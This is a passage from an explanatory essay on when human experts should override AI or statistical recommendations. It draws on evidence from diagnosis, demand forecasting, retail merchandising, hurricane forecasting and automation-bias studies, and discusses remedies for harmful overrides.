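Physicians may not catch an AI assistant's errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians interviewed simulated patients with or without an AI assistant. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same first diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not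 see it.

The difference between those last two figures was not statistically significant, and the research team included someone from the assistant's maker. The 38.8% is still informative, because these physicians made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its answer and so would have been in a poor position to correct it.

### The replies from medicine

Sumant Ranji, a physician, accepts that AI can do well on measurable tasks. But in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he argues that decades of work on the quality of care have taught medicine to distinguish a process, such as following a guideline, from an outcome, such as whether the patient recovers. A better process doesn't always lead to a better outcome. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which a language model improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how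 often treatment failed.

The point about outcomes is sound, and it applies to nearly all the evidence on language models described above. But the Kenyan trial is weaker evidence against the essay than it first appears, because it tested clinicians with AI support, and Emanuel and colleagues would expect a clinician to lose some of the benefit. The result is a reason not to judge AI by paperwork, but it can't show whether AI alone would have done better or worse.

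The American Medical Association, which represents physicians and so has a stake in the answer, objects on broader grounds. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The association's framework gives physicians lasting responsibility for human connection, clinical judgment and the proper use of technology. Patients may well want these things from a person. But a physician can explain a diagnosis, comfort a patient and discuss which treatments are worth having without the power to overrule the diagnosis.

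Whyte also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Chest pain is a poor example, though, because it was the complaint in the video study. Only 12% of physicians in that study initially sent the patient to the emergency department with the right dose of aspirin, and many gave better answers after reading GPT-4's advice.

Emanuel and colleagues concede to their critics that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that some recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better, and that language models can still behave unpredictably. They also exclude work that current robots can't do, such as surgery and childbirth. The remaining disagreement is largely about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept a wider role for AI delays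 decisions about how to use it and pay for it, while Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics before anyone replaces clinicians.

A trial that could settle the question would randomly assign patients to AI alone, to a physician alone or to a physician who can overrule the AI, then record every override and the patient's outcome. Such a trial would be difficult to run now because, as epocrates notes in its summary of the essay, insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and regulatory and liability rules are written for care that a person supervises.

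## Demand planners and hurricane forecasters who adjust a model's forecast

Researchers can score the changes people make to a model's forecast more easily in demand planning and hurricane forecasting than in medicine, because the actual sales and storm tracks are soon known. Most of these changes are partial. A planner who raises a sales forecast from 600 units to 650 keeps most of the system's number, and her change makes the forecast more accurate only if sales exceed 625, the midpoint.

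*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. The companies' software used simple statistical methods, such as exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. Planners reviewed the software's forecasts with colleagues from departments such as sales and marketing, then agreed on final ones. In three of the four companies, their changes improved accuracy on average.

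Planners at the food company changed 91% of forecasts, while those at the retailer, who had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, changed about 8%. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives an average of 75%. That figure must mainly describe the three manufacturers, because most of the forecasts came from the retailer, and an earlier version of the research, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports that planners changed only 19% of all forecasts.

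### Small changes and upward changes

The 2006 paper gives these results for the manufacturers. "Smaller" and "larger" changes are those below and above the median size, and errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Change | Smaller changes in the right direction | Larger changes in the right direction | Average error before and after | Median error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% | 29.1%, then 39.6% | 20.2%, then 17.6% |
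| Downward | 63% | 79% | 46.9%, then 26.6% | 20.7%, then 15.7% |

Random changes would go in the right direction about half the time, so the smaller upward changes were only slightly better than guesses. Large changes did better, probably because planners needed a better reason to make them. A planner who doubles a forecast may face questions from senior managers if sales then collapse, so she is likely to do it only when she knows about something like a big promotion. Such an event is a true "broken leg" because the statistical system often has no information about it.

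Small changes often had weaker grounds. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that some planners kept their changes small because their information was unreliable, while others made small changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early, before people get tired. Planners also found explanations for random movements in sales. They might attribute one jump to customers stocking up before a price rise, then blame high interest rates for the lack of a similar jump a year earlier.

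Upward changes did worse partly because they were too large. For the products whose forecasts the manufacturers' planners raised, the system's median forecast was about 10% too low, and the planners' was about 9% too high. The planners were right to raise these forecasts but raised them by roughly twice as much as they should have. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

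About 34% of the manufacturers' upward changes were also in the wrong direction. When planners made another upward change in the period after a wrong one, it was wrong 43% of the time. If the first error had come from expecting a promotion to work a month too early, the second change should usually have been right.

The average errors in the table exaggerate the difference between upward and downward changes. Suppose the system forecasts 100 units and a planner raises this to 150. If sales are 50, the error rises from 100% to 200%, but if sales are 200, it falls only from 50% to 25%. Percentage errors therefore give more weight to forecasts that are too high than to those that are too low. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, warn that such measures are generally unsuitable for judging these changes,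 because low sales figures and extreme values distort them. The median errors are less sensitive to extremes, and by that measure upward changes helped slightly and downward changes helped about twice as much.

The same problem affects the main estimate of what planners could gain by making fewer changes. Fildes and Goodwin report that the manufacturers' changes reduced average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on upward changes would have reduced it by more than 20. The 2006 figures suggest that the 20-point gain applies only to the forecasts planners lowered. Averaged over every forecast they changed, the gain would be about 9 points. That would still be a large improvement, but a ban would also block increases based on knowledge of a promotion.

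### Were the planners overconfident?

Fildes and Goodwin conclude that the planners were overconfident, because they usually felt they had good reasons for changes that often did not help. They also suggest an illusion of control, in which the effort of adjusting a forecast makes people feel they can predict random movements. But they did not ask planners to estimate their own accuracy or the system's, so the evidence is indirect. An experiment by Lim and O'Connor, described in the 2006 paper, makes the explanation more plausible. Participants kept adjusting statistical forecasts even when a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

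At the retailer, planners' upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%, partly because the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. A number chosen for that purpose should usually be higher than sales. The planners called these numbers "forecasts," so other managers could easily have taken them for predictions of the most likely sales. The retailer's software was also a poor standard of comparison, because repeating the previous period's sales would have been more accurate.

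More recent evidence is less favorable to planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm. The paper found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly predictive of future sales.

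### Merchants who kept products that a tool wanted to remove

A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily earn a company more money. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured how overrides affected profit at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's data-driven tool predicted demand for each part at each store and flagged poor sellers for removal. The merchants who decided what the stores stocked rejected more than half of the tool's choices and kept the parts, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

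In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The difference in profit between the two groups of stores therefore measures the effect of the overrides.

Overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. They raised profit by more than 23% for products in the growth stage, which were new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

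The merchants seem to have had private information about the new parts, which have little sales history for an algorithm to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows which parts are wearing out before an independent retailer sells many of them. Merchants told the researchers that they often discussed this kind of information with suppliers. For an older part, the store's own sales record already contains much of what a supplier could tell them.

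The experiment doesn't show why merchants kept so many of the older parts. They may have overrated their own judgment, disliked removing products they had chosen, or feared complaints from stores that ran out.

### A second experiment with the opposite result

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later field experiment at a spare parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out what to stock. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

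Merchants may have done better in the second experiment because they had a say in the forecast but not the final decision. But the tasks also differed. In the first experiment, merchants could only overrule the tool on products it had flagged as poor sellers, so they had fewer chances to be right. A fair comparison would test both kinds of authority on the same products.

Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix breaks down the results of their experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. On the 521 growth products, merchants' changes to the forecasts cut the mean squared error (adjusted for the number of stores) from 5.98 to 2.35. On the rest, the error barely moved, from 2.26 to 2.25. The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about 97% of the net gain in profit. In three of the five lower-margin tenths, changes seem to have reduced profit slightly. Merchants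 still changed the forecasts for 79% of low-margin established products, compared with 82% of high-margin ones.

The appendix also explains how people with real private information can make forecasts worse. A merchant's changes contain some noise of their own, and they help only if they cancel enough of the algorithm's errors to make up for it. Ignoring any steady bias, the effect is:

change in error variance = variance of the merchant's changes + 2 × covariance of those changes with the algorithm's errors

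An error here is the forecast minus actual demand. The covariance between the merchants' changes and the algorithm's errors is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. It is zero if their changes are unrelated to the errors, in which case the changes only add noise. In the experiment, the changes had a variance of 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the error variance fell by about 1,768. If the covariance had been −1,000, the error variance would have risen by 361, even though the merchants would still have known something useful.

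### How the National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts

The systems in the demand planning study were simple, but forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) now work with modern AI. Every six hours, they forecast the location of a storm's center and the strength of its winds at intervals up to 120 hours ahead. The NHC publishes a detailed comparison of their forecasts with the models'.

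As Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report*, the track error is the distance between the forecast position and where the storm's center actually was, according to an analysis after the storm. The report gives it in nautical miles, each about 1.85 kilometers. Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill, which compares the error with that of a baseline:

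skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but not the current state of the atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic comparison, its average error at 48 hours was 191 nautical miles, while the official forecast's was 49.2. The official forecast therefore had a skill of 74%.

In 2025 the Center used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time. Google DeepMind's model starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere and predicts what will happen next from patterns in past weather and hurricanes, whereas conventional models solve physical equations. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), AI models can produce a forecast in minutes on an ordinary laptop, while conventional models take hours on a supercomputer. The Center's comparison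 uses the average of many DeepMind forecasts of the same storm.

These are the average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles. HCCA is a "corrected consensus" that blends several models according to their past performance and is meant to remove their biases.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: HCCA |
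|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had errors 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's from 24 to 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model as slightly better from 12 to 72 hours. The difference in skill looks small, at 78% against 74% for 48 hours, because skill compares both forecasts with a very inaccurate baseline. In the eastern Pacific, the model was ahead from 36 hours onward, with errors 27% smaller at 96 hours and 22% smaller at 120.

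These averages come from few storms. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific. The remaining Atlantic comparison includes 193 forecasts made 12 hours ahead but only 59 made 120 hours ahead, and many of these are forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart. A single storm can change the result. Local 10 reports that Hurricane Melissa raised the main American weather model's Atlantic errors by roughly 20–30% at four to seven days ahead.

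### Where the forecasters did better

The forecasters did better than the aids they had relied on before. Their track errors were smaller than those of all three standard consensus models in the comparison for forecasts up to 96 hours ahead in the Atlantic and 60 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's model may explain some of this success, because the forecasters could see its output.

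The official forecasters were also better at predicting wind speed in the eastern Pacific, where their average error was smaller than DeepMind's at every interval. At 72 hours, it was 10.5 knots, compared with DeepMind's 12.9. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's wind forecasts were slightly better from 36 to 60 hours, and the official forecasts were better at 12 hours.

Rapid intensification, an increase of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum winds within 24 hours, is one of the hardest things to forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. On this measure, the forecasters outperformed the model guidance from 2023 to 2025. DeepMind's model was available only in the last of those seasons, so this is mostly a comparison with older models. Local 10 reports that in 2025 DeepMind's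 group of forecasts was the best at giving the probability of rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but performed poorly at shorter range.

Forecasters also try to avoid sudden reversals. If a model's track moves 60 miles east, a forecaster may move the official track only 20 miles and wait to see whether the next run shows the same shift. Her caution adds 40 miles of error if the new track is right, but if the model swings back, she avoids giving emergency managers two contradictory forecasts within a few hours. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts at around 96 and 120 hours changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the main models in the Center's comparison, which did not include DeepMind's model.

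Average error does not measure how much a forecast shifts from one update to the next. One example is Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on a more easterly path, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought that the official forecast had found the track sooner and more steadily. The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent, which explains part of the gap between its errors and DeepMind's.

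### DeepMind's second season

By September 6, 2026, DeepMind's model was again more accurate than the official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. Franklin compiled these figures, which combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. For wind speed, the model was about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was more accurate than both.

The 2026 record has more data on the Pacific than the Atlantic. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific and 10 in the Atlantic, where only one became a hurricane. That hurricane, Isaias, came in October, after the period Franklin's figures cover. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, writes that DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models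 first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana. The forecast was impressive, but one storm adds little to an average. Google DeepMind (2026), in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, says more generally that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

### How much weight the model has earned

Hurricane forecasting is a mild case of overriding because forecasters blend many models, including DeepMind's since 2025, rather than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. Even when the official track differs from DeepMind's, the forecaster may have moved it a long way toward DeepMind's.

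In 2025 the forecasters also had good reason for caution. DeepMind's model had no track record in live use at the Center, and forecasts from some AI models sometimes arrived late. Trusting AI models in general would not have served them well either, because accuracy varied by model and task. According to Local 10, the European weather center's AI model predicted tracks better than the official forecast did that year, but its wind forecasts had essentially no skill.

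The formula for the best weight, applied to the 2025 record, gives an estimate of how much weight DeepMind's model deserved. The model should be compared with the forecaster's other guidance, because the official forecast may already include some of DeepMind's. HCCA can stand in for that guidance. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, its average error was 52.5 nautical miles and DeepMind's was 41.4. The Center's report does not give the correlation between their errors, so the table shows several possible values.

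| Correlation between errors | Best weight on DeepMind | Best weight on HCCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.79 or more | 1 | 0 |

This calculation is rough because it treats average distances as standard deviations, assumes that neither forecast is biased, and uses one season's errors. But across this range of correlations, DeepMind's model should have received most of the weight.

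The official forecast's error at 48 hours was 49.2. Suppose forecasters had simply mixed HCCA with DeepMind's model. That error would then imply a weight on DeepMind of only about 0.11 if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, or 0.15 if the correlation was 0.7. The real weight could have been higher, because forecasters also use other models and try to avoid sudden changes. But a more even mixture would probably have been more accurate. At a correlation of 0.7, equal weights would have reduced the error to about 43.

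By 2026 the forecasters had a full season's evidence, which makes the gap of up to 30% at five days harder to excuse. The gap could come from automation neglect or from smoothing the forecasts to keep them consistent. The published errors aren't enough to tell which, and the forecasters did not report how accurate they thought they and the model were. A simple check would be to record the forecaster's best estimate of the track before she smooths it for publication. If that estimate were as accurate as DeepMind's, the smoothing would explain the gap.

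The case for giving DeepMind's model more weight is also much stronger for track than for wind speed. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, its wind errors were larger than HCCA's at every interval, so a forecaster could reasonably follow the model closely for a storm's track and rely more on other guidance for its wind speed.

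## Ways to reduce harmful overrides without losing useful ones

Experts who start to accept more of a system's advice will also accept more of its errors, unless something helps them tell good advice from bad. Almost every remedy for harmful overrides therefore risks automation bias, which means giving a system's prediction more weight than its accuracy warrants.

### What wrong advice does to experts

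*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received error-free recommendations, while the researchers inserted errors into three of the other group's six. The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the others scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

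If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the effect of not getting the correct advice that the other group received.

*World of ScoreCraft* (2025) tested sleep technologists, who classify short stretches of overnight recordings by stage of sleep, with and without recommendations. On standard recordings, they were right 85.4% of the time without recommendations, 90.8% with correct recommendations and 82.1% with incorrect ones. At those rates, recommendations raise average accuracy if more than about 38% of them are correct. Incorrect recommendations may have been more common on difficult recordings, though, in which case these figures exaggerate both the harm and the benefit.

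The effect was much larger among breast-screening readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 experienced NHS readers to examine 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The AI missed the cancer in 14 women. For these women, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers also looked at slightly fewer points on the image per second. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that the woman was healthy.

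False alarms had the opposite effect. Among 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The software displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman whose marks scored between 10 and 35. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked an area as suspicious without the AI, and two did so with it.

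The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in normal screening, and the study had no comparison group that read the images twice without AI. Still, the researchers sensibly advise software makers to reduce missed cancers first, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They add that this shouldn't increase the number of marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. That may be hard, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to mark more areas. A separate study in Milan found that radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports.

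Physicians can miss an AI system's errors even when they see the results of their decisions. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups recovered at the same rates, 70% with the drug and 20% without it.

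The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterward, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. Following the labels would have made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of the first group received the drug. To notice the error, a physician had to limit the comparison to treated patients in each group.

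In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the right answer was zero. The gap between the two ratings shows the influence of the labels. The physicians probably believed the drug worked at all because most patients recovered, which often leads people to credit a useless treatment. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested.

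### How people can reject good advice and accept bad advice

The same person can show both automation neglect and automation bias. Berger and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which treats the ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from the general willingness to accept advice. In their ten datasets, people switched to the system's answer in only 34% of disagreements in which the system was right and in 20% of those in which it was wrong. They were therefore both reluctant to accept advice and poor at choosing which advice to accept.

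Suppose that a person forms an impression of how trustworthy each recommendation is and accepts it if that impression is above a cutoff. If the impressions from right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width, acceptance rates of 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice put the centers of the curves only about 0.43 standard deviations apart. The system disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. The table shows roughly what would happen if people became more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it.

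| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 20% | None (actual behavior) |
| 50% | 33% | +1.6 points |
| 70% | 54% | +3.2 points |
| 90% | 80% | +3.9 points |
| 100% | 100% | +3.5 points |

Trusting these systems more would help because they were right in most disagreements, but the gain peaks at about four points. At that point, people would accept about 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, so they would provide little protection against a serious error. To improve further, they would need to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

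A fixed habit can also produce both errors. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people often blended their own judgment with an algorithm's, relying on the algorithm too much when their own insight was valuable and too little when it was not. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 600 units, a planner expects 400, and she settles on 500 because she always splits the difference. She has given the model too much weight if she knows about a factory fire, and too little if she has only a hunch.

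### Allowing small changes

People may accept a system more readily if they can change its answer a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with participants who predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. The researchers told participants that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people in a laboratory, 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 76% did when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

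The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second study, with 816 online participants, 71% chose the model when they could change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% did when the limit was 2. When they could make no changes, 47% chose it. Participants who could make changes were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

In a third study, most of the 818 participants kept using the model after they learned how large their errors had been. In the second round, people who chose to make limited changes to the model's forecasts had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who chose unlimited changes, 18.2 for those who chose the model's forecasts alone, and 24.5 for those who used only their own. These groups were self-selected, but the researchers randomly assigned who was offered limited changes and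 who was offered unlimited ones, and people offered limited changes did better.

Letting people make small changes to forecasts makes them more willing to use forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a further experiment, it raised the share of people who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. People seem to want some control over any imperfect source.

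The participants were not professionals, and they had the same nine facts about each student as the model, so they had no private information for the limit to exclude. A planner who knows about a factory fire may need to cut a forecast by half, and a limit of 10% would stop her. Limits also allow only small changes, and demand planners' small upward adjustments were barely better than guesses. The method is most promising where experts would otherwise ignore the system. If they already start from its forecast, letting them change it could add errors. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest testing the method with professional forecasters.

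### Using a second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues propose that the expert and the AI judge each case separately, without the expert seeing the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. Nobody has to judge the quality of advice or give up an answer they have already chosen.

Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, with gains in every dataset ranging from 0.2 to 6.6 points. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received its advice switched to its answer about half as often. But when the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, while people who received its advice did so in 80%.

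The method is not necessarily more accurate than the AI alone. Disagreements in which the AI is right make up 21% of all cases, and those in which it is wrong make up 13%. At these rates, the tiebreakers would replace about six right AI answers with wrong ones and correct about six AI errors in every 100 cases. The method therefore removes most of the average harm from overriding in these datasets, but accuracy stays roughly what it would be if everyone accepted every recommendation.

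It can add more when the people are skilled and make different mistakes. If each person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent of each other's and the AI's, the two people together overrule the AI correctly only when both are right, and wrongly only when both are wrong. The AI accuracy above which they do net harm is:

break-even accuracy = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

Harmful overrides can be reduced by requiring two people to reach the same answer independently before they override the AI. Suppose each question has two possible answers, each person is right 80% of the time, and errors are independent. Before considering the AI's answer, two people who agree are right 94.1% of the time, compared with 80% for one person answering alone. With a 90% accurate AI, this rule would give an overall accuracy of 92.8%. Shared errors would lower both the 94.1% and the 92.8%.

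The choice of tiebreaker also matters. Among people with low unaided accuracy, the method did 17 points better than advice when the tiebreaker was highly accurate, but 1 point worse when the tiebreaker was also weak. Organizations could therefore save their best experts for disagreements. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, which would be a serious expense where only one person normally decides. Breast-screening programs already use two readers, but the arbitration panels that overruled Google's AI saw its marks before deciding, so their judgments were not independent of it.

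These results come from recombining judgments that people had already made without AI, not from a live trial. A physician who knows that a colleague and an AI disagreed about a case may approach it differently from one who is reading the next image.

### Showing when the system is likely to be wrong

An expert would make better overrides if she knew which recommendations were doubtful. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and labels 200 of the 1,000 as uncertain. If the system is right in 140 of those 200 and the expert would be right in 160, she can raise the number of correct answers to 920 by using her own answers only for the uncertain cases. But if the label is uninformative and the system is right in 180 of the 200, while the expert would still be right in 160, the same policy lowers the number to 880.

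A current language model's confidence doesn't always indicate whether it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that using confidence to assign each case to a person or to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, largely because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

On the questions where the model was least confident, the same researchers instead showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. But most of the benefit came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

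Explanations alone have a mixed record. Four of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used included a total of 16 versions in which an AI explained its answers. The explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Dermatologists who received explanations for skin cancer diagnoses were no more accurate than those who received only the AI's answer. Warning people that a particular answer is doubtful could work better than explaining why the AI gave it, but only if the warnings correctly identify doubtful answers.

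### Feedback on past overrides

Experts can't get better at choosing when to override if they never learn how their earlier overrides turned out. *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2011) followed 21 managers who forecast monthly sales for a drug company in 21 countries. In 2007 the company brought the managers to its headquarters and showed them how they had been changing the statistical forecasts and how accurate their own forecasts had been. It also explained how the forecasting software worked.

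Before the session, the managers changed more than 99.7% of the forecasts, and afterward they still changed about 98.4%. But their changes were smaller relative to the forecasts, and the share of upward changes fell from 57.1% to 53.6%. Their average error had exceeded the software's by 1.8% of actual sales, and that gap shrank to 0.2%. The improvement was not statistically significant, although another measure of error gave somewhat stronger evidence (p = 0.066).

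The study had no control group. It compared a full year before the session with only three months after it, and the managers received several kinds of information at once. The feedback may have helped, but even then the managers did not beat the software on average.

The content of the feedback probably matters. Radiologists who learned that an AI had been more accurate than they were on prostate scans still overrode it about as often, whereas students who received detailed feedback on their overconfidence relied more on an equation. Meehl's proposed tally of how often an expert's exceptions turn out to be right seems more relevant than an overall score. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that future studies compare feedback about the AI's accuracy with feedback about both the AI and the participant.

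Compliance alone is also a poor measure of feedback. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the fashion chain Zara who received recommended clearance prices. According to UCLA Anderson Review, small changes to the information displayed led managers to follow the recommendations more often. This improves pricing only if the additional recommendations they accept are better than the prices they would have chosen.

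In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane proposes that radiologists keep a record, writing one line whenever they overrule an AI or it changes their minds. He also recommends that they form their own reading before opening the AI's. Both proposals are untested. Reading first may protect radiologists from a wrong suggestion, but it also gives them an answer of their own to defend when the AI is right.

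### Requiring a reason

Requiring a written reason makes an override slightly harder, which should discourage casual changes more than well-founded ones. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) tested this in a forecasting experiment with occasional disruptions from special events. People made better use of the statistical forecast, and were more accurate, when they had to record a reason for changing it. Making the statistical forecast the default and requiring an explicit request to change it also helped. Asking people to enter an adjustment instead of a new forecast was less successful.

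Requiring experts to give a reason for an override can become a formality. Federal probation officers had to justify their discretionary overrides, but many cited facts that the risk tool had already counted. A stricter rule could require experts to name a relevant fact the system lacks and explain how someone else could check it. This would separate overrides based on such facts from those based on hunches, but it needs its own trial.

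Requiring experts to explain themselves could also backfire if they worry about how they look to others. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), such worries led participants to follow an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew it was 85% accurate. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The paper estimates that the answers they used instead were right only about 25% of the time. Supervisors who read the reasons for overrides should make clear that agreeing with the system is not a sign of incompetence.

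### Blocking the worst overrides

An organization can also let experts propose overrides and then reject those likely to do harm. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested this at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm set discounts for most products, but managers could replace them with larger ones. The managers knew about fashion trends the algorithm might miss. However, they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it.

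In an experiment with about 32,000 products in 12 countries, a company predicted how price overrides would change profit margins compared with the system's prices, then blocked a random selection of the overrides it expected to perform poorly. Blocking them raised profit, and the gain was larger for overrides predicted to perform worse.

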